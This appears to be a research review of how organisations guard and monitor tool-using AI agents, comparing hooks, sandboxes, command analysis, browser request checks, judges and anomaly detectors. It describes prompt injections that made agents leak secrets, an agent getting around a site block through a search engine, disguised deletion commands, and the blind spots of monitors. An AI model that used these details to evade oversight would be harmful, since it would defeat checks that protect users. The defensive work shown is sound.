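### How the guards performed in tests

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks that they selected themselves, drawing on published techniques. Aegis blocked all 48. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing "OR". The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation.

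The delay is small compared with the seconds a language model may take to respond. The detection result is harder to interpret because the developers chose both the patterns and the attacks. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Yuan and colleagues note that the guard may miss new variants.

APort tested the Passport against human attackers in a public game called Vault, where players try to talk an AI banking agent into making an unauthorised transfer. On the easiest level, where the policy had high limits and accepted any recipient, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model refused to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy engine denied only five of the requests it received. On the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

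Uchibeke concludes that the policy determined the outcome, but the two conditions also had different players, who chose which level to attempt. The 74.6% is the success rate under a very loose policy, so it does not measure an agent without the Passport. The paper is also inconsistent about the restrictive policy, which in one place gives the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero, and in another permits transfers to approved recipients within a limit.

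If the agent had no capabilities, the guard would have denied legitimate transfers too, and a working hook would have guaranteed zero successes. The test reports no legitimate payments, so it can't be used to calculate a false-block rate either. It is evidence that players could not get around the hook through conversation. Players also produced 150 malformed calls on the hardest level, and the engine denied all of them.

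Sankar and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work more carefully. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent follows written rules while serving simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They translated the rules that a tool check could enforce into Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its policies. They then ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each.

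Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard they executed none. This was guaranteed, because LeanGuard enforces the same rules that define a forbidden call. Its effect on task completion had to be measured. When LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. Nearly all of the drop came from the shop, where success fell by 8.6 percentage points.

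LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across two guarded conditions, while 33 calls did damage in the unguarded one. The gap is partly because the 33 exclude calls that lacked only the customer's consent, which the team could not check afterwards. But many of the stopped calls would have achieved nothing anyway, including more than 500 to tools that the agent did not have, such as functions on the customer's own phone. A supplier's count of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of the harm a guard has prevented.

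### Harm that the rules allow

A transfer of 400 dollars to the account on a forged invoice can satisfy every rule about amounts and totals. A list of approved recipients would stop it, but only if the organisation can say in advance whom the agent may pay. Qin and colleagues instead require that every action with side effects derive its authority from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent, so an invoice can inform the agent's reasoning but not authorise a payment. This principle covers more cases than a fixed list, but it cannot be applied with the certainty of a numerical limit, because someone or something has to interpret whether "settle this month's bills" authorises a payment to a new supplier.

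Some harm does not involve a tool call. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a platform for attacking agents, with a policy that let the agents read data but not change it. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which the harmful instruction comes in the prompt, from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

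LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false amount on a bill or a request for card details under a pretext. In 158 of these attacks, LeanGuard allowed no calls at all, so a stricter tool policy would not have stopped them.

LeanGuard's rules can also be wrong. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The mathematical proof shows that the program follows the rules, but not that the rules capture what the company meant. To look for gaps, the team had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements that the rules did not cover. In some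 cases the guard had received false evidence of consent, because another model stood in for the screen on which a customer would confirm an action.

Software can find some faults in a policy before anyone uses it. One basic check is whether the rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every policy if the rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether they are zero. A program can always find the answer for a more limited policy language, in which counters only increase and rules compare them with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps and revoked access, so an organisation that needs only such rules has a reason to avoid a more powerful one.

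All of these guarantees also depend on the action reaching the check, and some actions bypass it. The Passport relies on the harness to run its hook, and Aegis does not cover calls made outside the software it instruments.

### What happens after a denial

When a guard denies a call, the agent usually continues working. It may repeat the call, try something else or give up, depending partly on the guard's response. The Passport returns a denial code with a human-readable explanation, for example that the recipient is not on the approved list.

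Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining why a call was blocked helps the agent. In one condition, LeanGuard returned a message saying only that the call had not run. In the other, the message also named the rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With the explanation, blocked calls across all five models fell from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered more often, meaning they met the missing requirement and then completed the action. They recovered after 48 denied actions (9.1%) with the explanation, compared with 34 (5.5%) without it.

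Even with an explanation, agents failed to recover from about nine in ten denials. In many of these cases, the policy would never have permitted the action, so giving up was the right response. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but this difference could be due to chance. Success rose for four models and fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations probably did not cause most of that fall. The largest model completed 43 tasks only when explanations were turned off, and in 35 of them it received no denial, and therefore no explanation, when they were turned on.

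In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a version that limits retries. Their guards check each proposed call for missing arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary work. If the guards find a problem, they send the agent corrective feedback, and after two failed retries they block the call and alert a person. The team, most of whom work for the agent company Vectara, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 580 scenarios with and without the guards. With the guards, the agent passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. If the gains had come from random variation between runs, more of the earlier successes should have turned into failures.

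Feedback can correct the omission of a necessary call, but allowing and denying calls cannot. This was the agent's most common mistake in these scenarios, and it leaves a gate with nothing to deny. The guards could point out the omission when the agent proposed its next step. Naik and colleagues describe the guards as rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes the decisions, so the guards can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other LLM judge. The same model also generated the scenarios and graded the results.

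A guard could also correct the call itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a denied call and proves that the policy permits the result. They ran it on 252 recorded denials caused by faulty arguments, and it found a correction for 88, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the experiment does not show whether they would have completed more tasks. A corrected call may also differ from what the user wanted. If the agent asks to spend 70 when only 40 remains in the budget, the program can reduce the amount to 40, but that is useful only if a partial payment is acceptable.

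Retries can also help an attacker. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. With a different judge, the gate prevented 29 attacks and 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes these additional successes to the gate's effect on what the agent did next, although some may reflect chance differences between runs. Explaining a denial could make this worse by revealing the guard's limits. An agent that learns it may not transfer more than 5,000 dollars at once can split a larger payment into parts, so a guard that explains its denials also needs rules that track the total.

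## What if the agent runs code or works a screen instead of calling named tools?

A cap on `transfer` works because the call names the operation and puts the amount in its own field. But many agents act through more general tools. A coding agent usually has a tool that runs shell commands, and a browser agent has tools that click, type and scroll. A guard can check every such call and still fail to identify what the agent is about to do.

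### Commands and clicks

A call such as `bash(command)` is structured in form only, because its one argument is a program. These two commands both put the contents of `notes.txt` into `copy.txt`:

```bash
cp notes.txt copy.txt
cat notes.txt > copy.txt
```

A rule that forbids `cp` still allows the agent to copy a file with `cat`. The organisation could add a pattern for `cat`, but `tee`, `dd` or a line of Python would do the same job. A rule that matches the filename `copy.txt` fails if the command assembles the name from pieces.

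The same command can also have different effects. `make test` runs whatever the project's build file lists at that moment, and the agent may have just edited that file. No method can work out in advance what every possible program will do, so a guard that only reads commands must either refuse those it cannot analyse or allow some without knowing their effects.

A click carries even less information. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, give the example of a rule that lets a browser agent click only at the point (246, 1023). Clicking there might open a menu on one page and place an order on another, and even on the same page the effect can change with the screen resolution. If the mail-and-payments assistant paid bills through the bank's website, its click on "Confirm" would not include the recipient or the amount.

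Blocking one route to a page does not help much either. In an attack on OpenAI's browser agent Operator, a GitHub issue contained instructions to fetch the user's private email address from Hacker News and send it to the attacker. When Meng and colleagues tried to defend another browser agent by forbidding it from navigating to Hacker News, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

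### Replacing the general tool with narrow ones

The simplest remedy is to remove the general tool and rely on named ones, so that rules over typed arguments work again. An assistant that has `transfer` does not need a browser to pay bills, and an agent that summarises documents needs `read_file` but no shell.

This helps only if the general tool has been removed and the new tools do not run code that the agent controls. Even a tool as narrow-sounding as `run_tests` can run the agent's code, because it executes the project's test files and a coding agent writes test files.

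The main loss is convenience, since a developer has to foresee each operation and build a tool for it. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, studied the instruction files that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. Of the 1,127 rules that software could in principle check, 64% referred to something specific to the project, such as "the full test suite", without giving the command. Someone would have to work out those details for each project before building the narrow tools.

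On the web, the site's owner usually has to provide the tools. A shop could offer product search and purchase over MCP, and a guard could then check those calls. In December 2025, Meng and colleagues thought most sites were unlikely to do this soon, and noted that it had taken about two decades for a majority of sites to adopt encrypted connections.

### Analysing the command before it runs

If the agent needs a shell, a guard can examine each command more closely than a simple text pattern does. The command `r=rm; $r -rf reports` deletes a directory, but a search for the text `rm -rf` would miss it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard that first tries to undo such disguises. It rewrites commands in nine ways, including filling in variables, decoding escaped characters and joining quoted fragments, without running any part of the command.

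AgentTrust then checks the original and the rewritten versions of the command against 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and acts on the most severe result. It can allow the command, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. For some commands it also suggests a safer version, such as downloading a script and reading it before running it.

Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 actions, of which 344 were dangerous, 188 were safe and the rest were in between. In the table, a dangerous action counts as missed if the guard allowed it, with or without a warning. A safe action counts as flagged if the guard did anything except allow it.

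| Guard | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.03 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 6.4% | 2.1% | 2 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1,271 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 9 ms |

Without the step that undoes the disguises, AgentTrust missed 15.7% of the dangerous actions, or about 54 instead of 22. The combined guard has a low median time because it blocks many commands by rule alone, but decisions that use the judge take about 1.6 seconds on average.

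The judge alone missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules did, although Yang writes that AgentTrust did better than the alternatives on every measure. The rules were faster and flagged fewer safe actions. Yang also added rules for some of the actions that AgentTrust had originally missed and kept those actions in the test, which gave the rules an advantage over the judge. The miss rate on new commands is therefore probably higher than 6.4%.

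The analysis cannot follow data while a program runs. Yang's example is an upload command that sends whatever another program feeds into it. The command's text is the same whether the data is a public log or a customer database. AgentTrust also undoes only the outer layer when a command is encoded more than once. It gave one deletion command encoded this way a warning, which would have let the command run.

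The rules also do not work well on unfamiliar software. AgentTrust by default allows any command that matches no rule or pattern. An organisation can change the default to review, but people then have to approve harmless commands that no rule covers.

### Translating web requests into named actions

A browser guard can check the request that a click triggers, which is easier to interpret than the click itself. Clicking "Place order" has no effect on the shop until the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and that request usually has a recognisable form. Meng and colleagues' CELLMATE is a browser extension that checks these requests.

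It relies on an "agent sitemap", a file that maps a site's requests to action names. In the team's example for Amazon, a request to fetch the cart page is `ViewCart`, and a request that submits data to an address ending in `place-order` is `PlaceOrder`. The extension intercepts each request, looks up its action name and applies the policy for that action, regardless of how the agent reached the page.

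This makes a spending limit possible. If the user wants a coffee maker for at most 50 dollars, the policy permits `PlaceOrder` only if the total is no more than 50. On Amazon, the extension has to get the total from the checkout page and store it until the order request arrives. If the agent changed the quantity and ordered before the page updated, the stored total would be wrong, so CELLMATE uses a small proxy between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. A limit on each order would still allow two orders of 49 dollars, so CELLMATE can also count orders and permit only one.

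A language model selects the policies from a prepared list and fills in values such as the 50 dollars. It reads the user's request but no web pages, so text planted on a page cannot influence the choice. It can still make mistakes. On 32 shopping tasks with such values, the three models tested got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. The user has to confirm the proposed limits before the agent starts.

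To test CELLMATE's enforcement, the team replaced the agent with 12 scripts that each attempted an attack on the code-hosting site GitLab, such as deleting a project or registering the attacker's access key. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, which are a project's discussion threads. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

The scripts represent an agent that an attacker fully controls, which is harder to defend against than a real agent that might ignore the injected text. However, every attack needed an action the policy forbade. An attacker who made the agent paste a secret into an issue comment would have stayed within the policy. Meng and colleagues say CELLMATE cannot prevent this kind of misuse.

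The delay CELLMATE adds grows with the size of the sitemap. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without CELLMATE, 7.25% longer with 100 entries in the sitemap, and 15% longer with 300. GitLab documents roughly 190 operations for its users, so a realistic sitemap would fall between these two sizes.

Writing and maintaining the sitemaps is the greater burden. The team wrote entries for 51 GitLab operations by hand, and each additional site would need its owner or a trusted third party to do the same and update the file when the site changes. CELLMATE also does not check messages sent over WebSockets, the continuous connections many sites use for live updates, because the message format is often specific to the site.

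*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for agents that run code, which interprets the agent's actions by combining two records. It reads the agent's exchanges with its model where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts them, and it records the processes, files and connections that appear in the kernel. It links the two by timing, by which process started which, and by matching details such as filenames. A second model then reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

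In one test, a coding agent followed a link in a project's instructions to a page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. The test covered only this case, so it doesn't measure miss or false-alarm rates. The monitor only reports what it finds. It slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

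### Restricting what a program can reach

A sandbox limits what a running program can do, which avoids the problem of interpreting commands. It might let the agent write only to one project folder. With default-deny egress, it also blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed destinations. Neither `cp` nor `cat` can then write outside the folder, and an unexamined script cannot send data to an unlisted server.

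This limits the damage from code that the guard cannot interpret, but it cannot enforce a spending limit on an API that it permits. Suppose the assistant's script holds the bank credentials, and the network rule allows connections to the bank's payment API. The rule controls only whether the connection opens, and the amounts sent over it are encrypted. Even a guard that decrypted the traffic would have to parse the bank's API requests to recognise the payments and add them up, and an ordinary sandbox cannot do that.

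Yang points out that an agent can also send a customer database through a permitted connection without leaving its sandbox. For payments, the organisation can keep the bank credentials outside the sandbox and block the script's direct access to the bank. The script then has to request each payment through `transfer`, where a guard can apply the cap.

Default-deny egress also blocks legitimate work that needs an unlisted destination, such as installing a package from a new server. Each destination added to the list makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker another possible way to send data out. Meng and colleagues add that network filters outside the browser tend to be coarse and can affect other activity on the machine.

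ActPlane enforces rules about particular operations in the kernel. One rule kills `git commit` unless the project's tests have run successfully since the last change to the code. Other rules track data. If a process reads a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the process and passes the label on to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can then block any labelled process from opening a network connection. The labels do not show what a program copied, so the rule would also block harmless connections.

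ActPlane also returns an explanation of which rule the agent broke and how to comply, whereas a sandbox usually returns a bare "permission denied". Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on the same 114 violations without these explanations. It detected about three-quarters of the violations either way, but the agent went on to comply in 86 cases with explanations and only 27 without. With explanations, ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 permitted sequences of actions, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

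The team then tried ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, using rules that a language model wrote from each task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. The tasks asked outright for something with an unsafe effect, such as stealing credentials, so the descriptions often revealed the danger to the model writing the rules. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction appears only after the agent has started, so the description would not reveal it.

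The 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane did not stop involved harmful messages, harmful text inside files, or changes within another service, such as database edits. The kernel rules do not cover the contents of files or what a remote service does with a request. They also match particular programs, so a rule on `git` does not stop a custom program that does the same thing, although ActPlane can still detect that program's file writes and connections. ActPlane could enforce 45% of the 1,361 rules that the team found in project files. Another 38% concerned the contents of files.

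ActPlane slows agents only slightly, by 1.9% for a typical workload and up to 8.4% for a large software build. Portability is a bigger concern, since ActPlane requires Linux and features that not every kernel version provides.

### Predicting the outcome with a judge

A judge can assess a click from the page the agent is using, without a sitemap or site-specific rules. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset to measure how well models do this. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low risk or high risk. Adding an item to a cart is low risk because the user can reverse it. Sending an email or deleting an account is high risk because it may be permanent or affect other people.

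A judge receives the proposed action and a screenshot or text description of the page, then predicts the label. If the risk exceeds a level the user has chosen, the agent pauses so the user can approve, reject or change the action.

The most important measure is recall on high-risk actions, the share of them that the judge labels high risk. WebGuard reports that leading models score below 60%, and OpenAI's o3 scored between 26% and 51% depending on the websites and the form of the input. That summary is not quite accurate, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded 60% in most of the tests. But in the test where its recall was highest, it mislabelled most low-risk actions, so it would not have been a good judge overall.

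Training on the dataset helped more than using a larger model. It raised the recall of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 20% to 76%. On kinds of website absent from its training data, the trained model reached only 67%, so about one in three high-risk actions would have gone ahead without a pause. The team considers even 95% too low for financial transactions or legal commitments.

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. The dataset contains no deliberate attacks. A judge that reads the page also reads any text an attacker has put there, so prompt injection could reduce its recall below the levels in these tests.

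The trained models made some errors by judging a button by its label. They tended to rate "Checkout" as high risk, although on that site it only opened another page and did not place the order. They also overrated the risk of intermediate steps in a passport application, where nothing takes effect until the user submits the form. Each such error interrupts the user with a needless approval request, and people who receive many of these may start approving them without looking.

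Even a perfect risk label would not enforce the assistant's daily cap, because the definition rates payments of 20 dollars and 20,000 dollars as equally high risk, and the judge doesn't keep a running total of payments. The judge can, however, work where the other methods have little to check. For example, a desktop agent may edit a record in an installed accounting program without sending a recognisable web request or running a command, and the kernel might record only a write to a database file. WebGuard covers only websites, so its figures don't measure how well a judge would do on desktop programs.

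## What can be monitored when the agent belongs to someone else?

A company can build the mail-and-payments assistant on another company's model and still check every payment. The model runs on its provider's servers, but it only returns a request to call `transfer`. The company's own harness receives that request and makes the payment, so a guard in the harness can refuse the request. The guard can't do this for tools that the provider runs itself, such as Anthropic's web search.

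A company that subscribes to a finished assistant often cannot check its tool calls before they run. The vendor's software receives the model's requests and carries them out, so the company may first learn of a payment from its bank statement. An organisation assessing a product should therefore find out whose software turns the model's requests into actions, which matters much more than who trained the model.

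Some agents run in the vendor's harness but call tool servers that belong to the customer. Those calls arrive with the tool's name and arguments intact, so the customer can refuse them at a gateway or at the tool server.

### What each level of access exposes

An organisation that runs the harness can record anything that passes through it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists what such logs may contain: the state of the agent and its workflow, the inputs and results of each operation, times and costs, any reasoning visible in the model's output, and the permissions for an action. Some logging tools are built into the agent's own software. Others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system, and need no access to the agent's internals. An organisation that doesn't run the harness has to rely on interception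 at such boundaries, or on whatever the vendor chooses to share.

Copilot Studio gives external security systems much of the context behind a tool call. Before each call, Microsoft sends the customer's chosen system the user's latest prompt, recent chat messages, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed inputs and the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool. A judge could use this to compare a payment with the user's request. If the system returns "block", the agent stops and tells the user that it has blocked the message.

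The system has one second to answer, and by default the tool runs if no answer arrives. Administrators can choose to block the tool instead when the system is late or returns an error. However, Microsoft's documentation also states that the tool runs after one second without a decision, and does not mention this setting there. An organisation that relies on blocking should test it by deliberately delaying an answer. Microsoft skips the check for agents it calls "classic", and it still labelled the feature a preview in February 2026.

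A security product may use only part of what the hook provides. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* documentation describes a product that analyses the tool's name and inputs but ignores the prompt and the conversation. The product can allow or block a call but cannot edit it. It does not scan tool outputs, because Copilot Studio calls it only before a tool runs.

If the provider offers no hook, other records may still be available. The table compares them with a hook.

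| Record | What it usually contains | What is usually missing | Can the organisation stop the action there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's hook | The proposed call and some of the conversation | The result of the call | Yes, if it answers in time |
| Traffic through the organisation's gateway | Tool names, arguments and responses | The user's instruction, and calls to other servers | Yes |
| Exported audit log | Whatever the provider records, sometimes including prompts and arguments | Varies by provider | No |
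| Identity log | Sign-ins, resources requested and failed attempts | What the agent did after signing in | Only later sign-ins |
| Target system's record | Completed payments, sent messages or changed files | The reason for the action, and effects elsewhere | Yes, if the system can apply rules |

Reading an agent's logs usually takes much less integration than blocking its actions. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes a security product, Arcjet, that can collect an agent's activity without changes to the application, either through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, or from Anthropic's Claude Compliance API. To enforce a policy, Arcjet has to return a decision to the application before the action runs, which requires an integration with the agent's framework. A customer who cannot change the agent may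 therefore be able to use only the monitoring features of such a product.

### One attack on two agents

The monitoring company Datadog has published a demonstration of how access to the harness changes what a guard can check. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki ran the same attack on an agent managed by Amazon's Bedrock Agents service and on one with a custom harness. Datadog sells a guard for agents with custom harnesses, so the demonstration should not count as a neutral test.

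In both cases, the user asked for a summary of a GitHub issue. The issue contained hidden instructions for the agent to fetch a dummy secret with a second tool and include it in the answer.

Amazon runs the managed agent's loop, while the customer supplies the function that carries out each tool call. Matsuzaki put a guard in this function, using Amazon's filtering service. The function receives the current call's name and arguments but none of the conversation, so the guard could not take into account that the user had asked only for a summary. It did detect the secret in the second tool's output.

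In the custom harness, Datadog's guard ran before the first model call, before each tool call, after each result and before the final answer, and it had access to the conversation each time. It allowed the user's request and the call that fetched the issue, then flagged the hidden text, the call for the secret, the secret itself and the final answer.

Matsuzaki had turned off blocking in both tests to observe the whole attack, and the managed agent's answer revealed the secret. Matsuzaki says either guard would have prevented the leak with blocking on. The custom harness offered more chances to prevent it, the first before the model had read the hidden text.

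In the managed design, the customer's function performs the action, so it can inspect the arguments and refuse to act. Matsuzaki's claim that this design offers no opportunity to evaluate the model's decision before the call runs is therefore too strong for many rules. For the mail-and-payments assistant, the function could enforce the daily cap, but it could not check whether the user had asked for the payment.

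The demonstration used one attack, and the two agents had different guards, so it does not isolate the effect of placement. It also included no ordinary tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the guards raise false alarms. Datadog's six checks took about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each and more than 10 seconds in total. Each check would have exceeded Copilot Studio's one-second limit, so a customer who wants a judge behind that hook needs a faster judge.

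### Baselines of normal use

An organisation that cannot inspect an agent's instructions can watch for changes in the agent's behaviour. A monitor first records a period of ordinary use and summarises it, for example as a list of the systems the agent uses and its typical number of sign-ins per day. It then compares new activity with this summary and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a limit.

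Suppose the assistant has paid the same 14 suppliers for three months, never more than twice in a week. Three payments to an unknown account within minutes would stand out by recipient and frequency. The first payment to a genuine new supplier would also stand out by recipient, and the record alone may not show why the assistant made it.

Van hamme, in *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails*, argues for monitoring of this kind because a filter on incoming text has to recognise every wording of an attack, whereas a monitor can look for the attack's effects, such as the use of an unfamiliar database or the retrieval of data outside the agent's normal scope. Workshop participants built guardrails to protect secrets and then attacked each other's, extracting every secret within 40 minutes. This is evidence against the participants' guardrails, but little evidence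 of how well a behavioural monitor would have done, because the workshop did not test one against the same attacks. Van hamme also writes for Blue41, which sells behavioural monitoring.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which detects suspicious sign-ins, applies baselines to identity logs. It flags an agent that requests resources it does not usually access or signs in more often than usual. It also flags failed attempts to reach resources the agent has no permission for, sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account looks risky, and activity that matches known attacks. An administrator can mark an agent as compromised manually.

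As of May 2026, all of these detections were offline, so they came after the activity and could not prevent it. They cover only agents that use Microsoft's Agent ID platform, and Microsoft's description gives no error rates. An identity log also contains too little to reveal many attacks. If a forged invoice led the assistant to pay a thief through its usual bank connection, the log would contain only one ordinary sign-in to a familiar resource.

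### Templates for the order of calls

When an agent follows a fixed procedure, a monitor can learn the order in which it normally uses its tools. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns this order from gateway logs. It uses each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their examples is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a second tool which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis works as follows:

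1. It sorts the tools into levels, using a record of normal runs. The department tools share a level because the agent may call them in any order.
2. It splits each run into short units. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
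4. For a new run, TraceAegis flags any unit that is absent from the record. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. A patient with foot pain whom the agent sends to an ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

The team tested TraceAegis on simulations of this agent and of one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. It generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent by giving the agents invented tasks and, for some of the attacks, false tool responses. Half of the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar, malicious sequences of steps. The rest followed a familiar sequence but included a wrong step, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

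With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs and 280 of the 300 in purchasing. The same model without templates caught 233 and 227. The published precision and accuracy are consistent with equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, which would put the false-alarm rates at about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. The paper's introduction swaps the two agents' overall scores.

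In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught every unfamiliar sequence, and its 20 misses were all familiar sequences with a wrong step. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, it missed 86 of the 150 sequences of this kind. The check on order is therefore much more dependable than the check on meaning, which relies on a language model's judgement.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers created 140 runs in which the sequence of steps was disturbed or a step was altered, and TraceAegis caught 132. In one run, planted text made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for this test.

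All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow. A general assistant that reads mail, looks up contracts and pays bills in whatever order each request requires would keep producing unfamiliar units. The record of normal runs also has to be free of attacks. TraceAegis adds new relations between tools as it processes more runs but never removes old ones, so an undetected attack in the record would make the same sequence acceptable in future.

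### Classifiers trained on attacks

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and attacked sessions. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much information about each call such a classifier needs. One version used only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number calculated from the arguments that does not reflect their meaning. Another used the text of the arguments and responses, converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.

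The main test used RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks. The attacks changed a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both. Zavrak scored each classifier by its AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A neural network scored 0.64 with metadata alone and 0.917 with the text. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 with the text. At its default threshold, it caught 92.7% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%. This matters when an organisation negotiates access to a vendor's logs, because a detector may lose most of its ability to recognise attacks of this kind if the vendor removes arguments and responses for privacy.

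Performance also depended heavily on the data. On a second benchmark, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best classifier scored 0.784. It caught 61.3% of attacks and raised false alarms on 21.1% of normal sessions.

A detector can look much better than it is when it is tested on the same tasks it was trained on. Zavrak tested on RAS-Eval tasks that were not used for training, and the metadata score was 0.64. When sessions from the same task appeared in both the training and test data, the score rose to about 0.90. Different tasks use different tools, so the classifier could do well by recognising the task. Buyers should ask whether a supplier tested its detector on tasks it had not been trained on.

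These scores come from agent sessions on benchmark tasks, not from attacks on working businesses. In RAS-Eval, the normal sessions came from eight models but the attacked ones came from only one, so the classifier may partly have learned that model's style, as Zavrak acknowledges. The detector needs the complete session, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop an attack in progress.

An organisation may also struggle to find enough labelled attacks. One of Zavrak's networks scored 0.80 with labels for a tenth of the RAS-Eval training data and 0.94 with labels for all of it. Training first on normal sessions, which needs no examples of attacks, did not make up the difference.

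Poorly balanced training data can make a detector useless. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on 80,851 examples, of which 35,026 were synthetic records of agent activity written with the help of another model. In a test on 15 harmless records, the trained model labelled 10 malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, 5 suspicious and none benign.

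The full results are worse than that rate suggests. The model labelled 9 of 15 malicious records correctly and the other 6 "suspicious", so it never used the label "benign". If "suspicious" and "malicious" both raised an alert, it would flag every record. One of the harmless workflows it called malicious was to query a database, make a PDF and email the report, which it interpreted as data theft.

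Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates was 90% attack-focused. That estimate looks too high, because his own breakdown includes 14,928 examples about the quality of ordinary answers, more than 18% of the total. Still, the data had few records of harmless agent workflows. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, with examples, did not change any of the scores. He recommends using the model only for alerts that a person reviews.

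The 66.7% false-positive rate comes from only 15 harmless records, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 90%. Del Rosario describes the test records as real in one place and synthetic in another. The result is a warning about how to train a detector, not an estimate of the error rate of behavioural monitoring in general.

### New tasks, new models and incomplete logs

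All of these methods can mistake a new task for an attack. If the user asks the assistant to book travel for the first time, it will contact unfamiliar systems in an unfamiliar order. Whoever reviews the alert has to find out what the user wanted, but a closed agent's logs may not include the request.

A harmful act can also look ordinary. In one of Zavrak's RAS-Eval tests, the neural network caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's inputs and its outputs, but only 21 of 57 that changed the inputs alone. Replacing one file path or account number with another changes little of the text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a model has a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Before the trigger, a monitor has nothing abnormal to detect, and afterwards a monitor without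 knowledge of the trigger cannot tell the response from intended behaviour. The survey also notes that detecting gradual changes requires baselines kept across sessions, which current agent frameworks do not provide.

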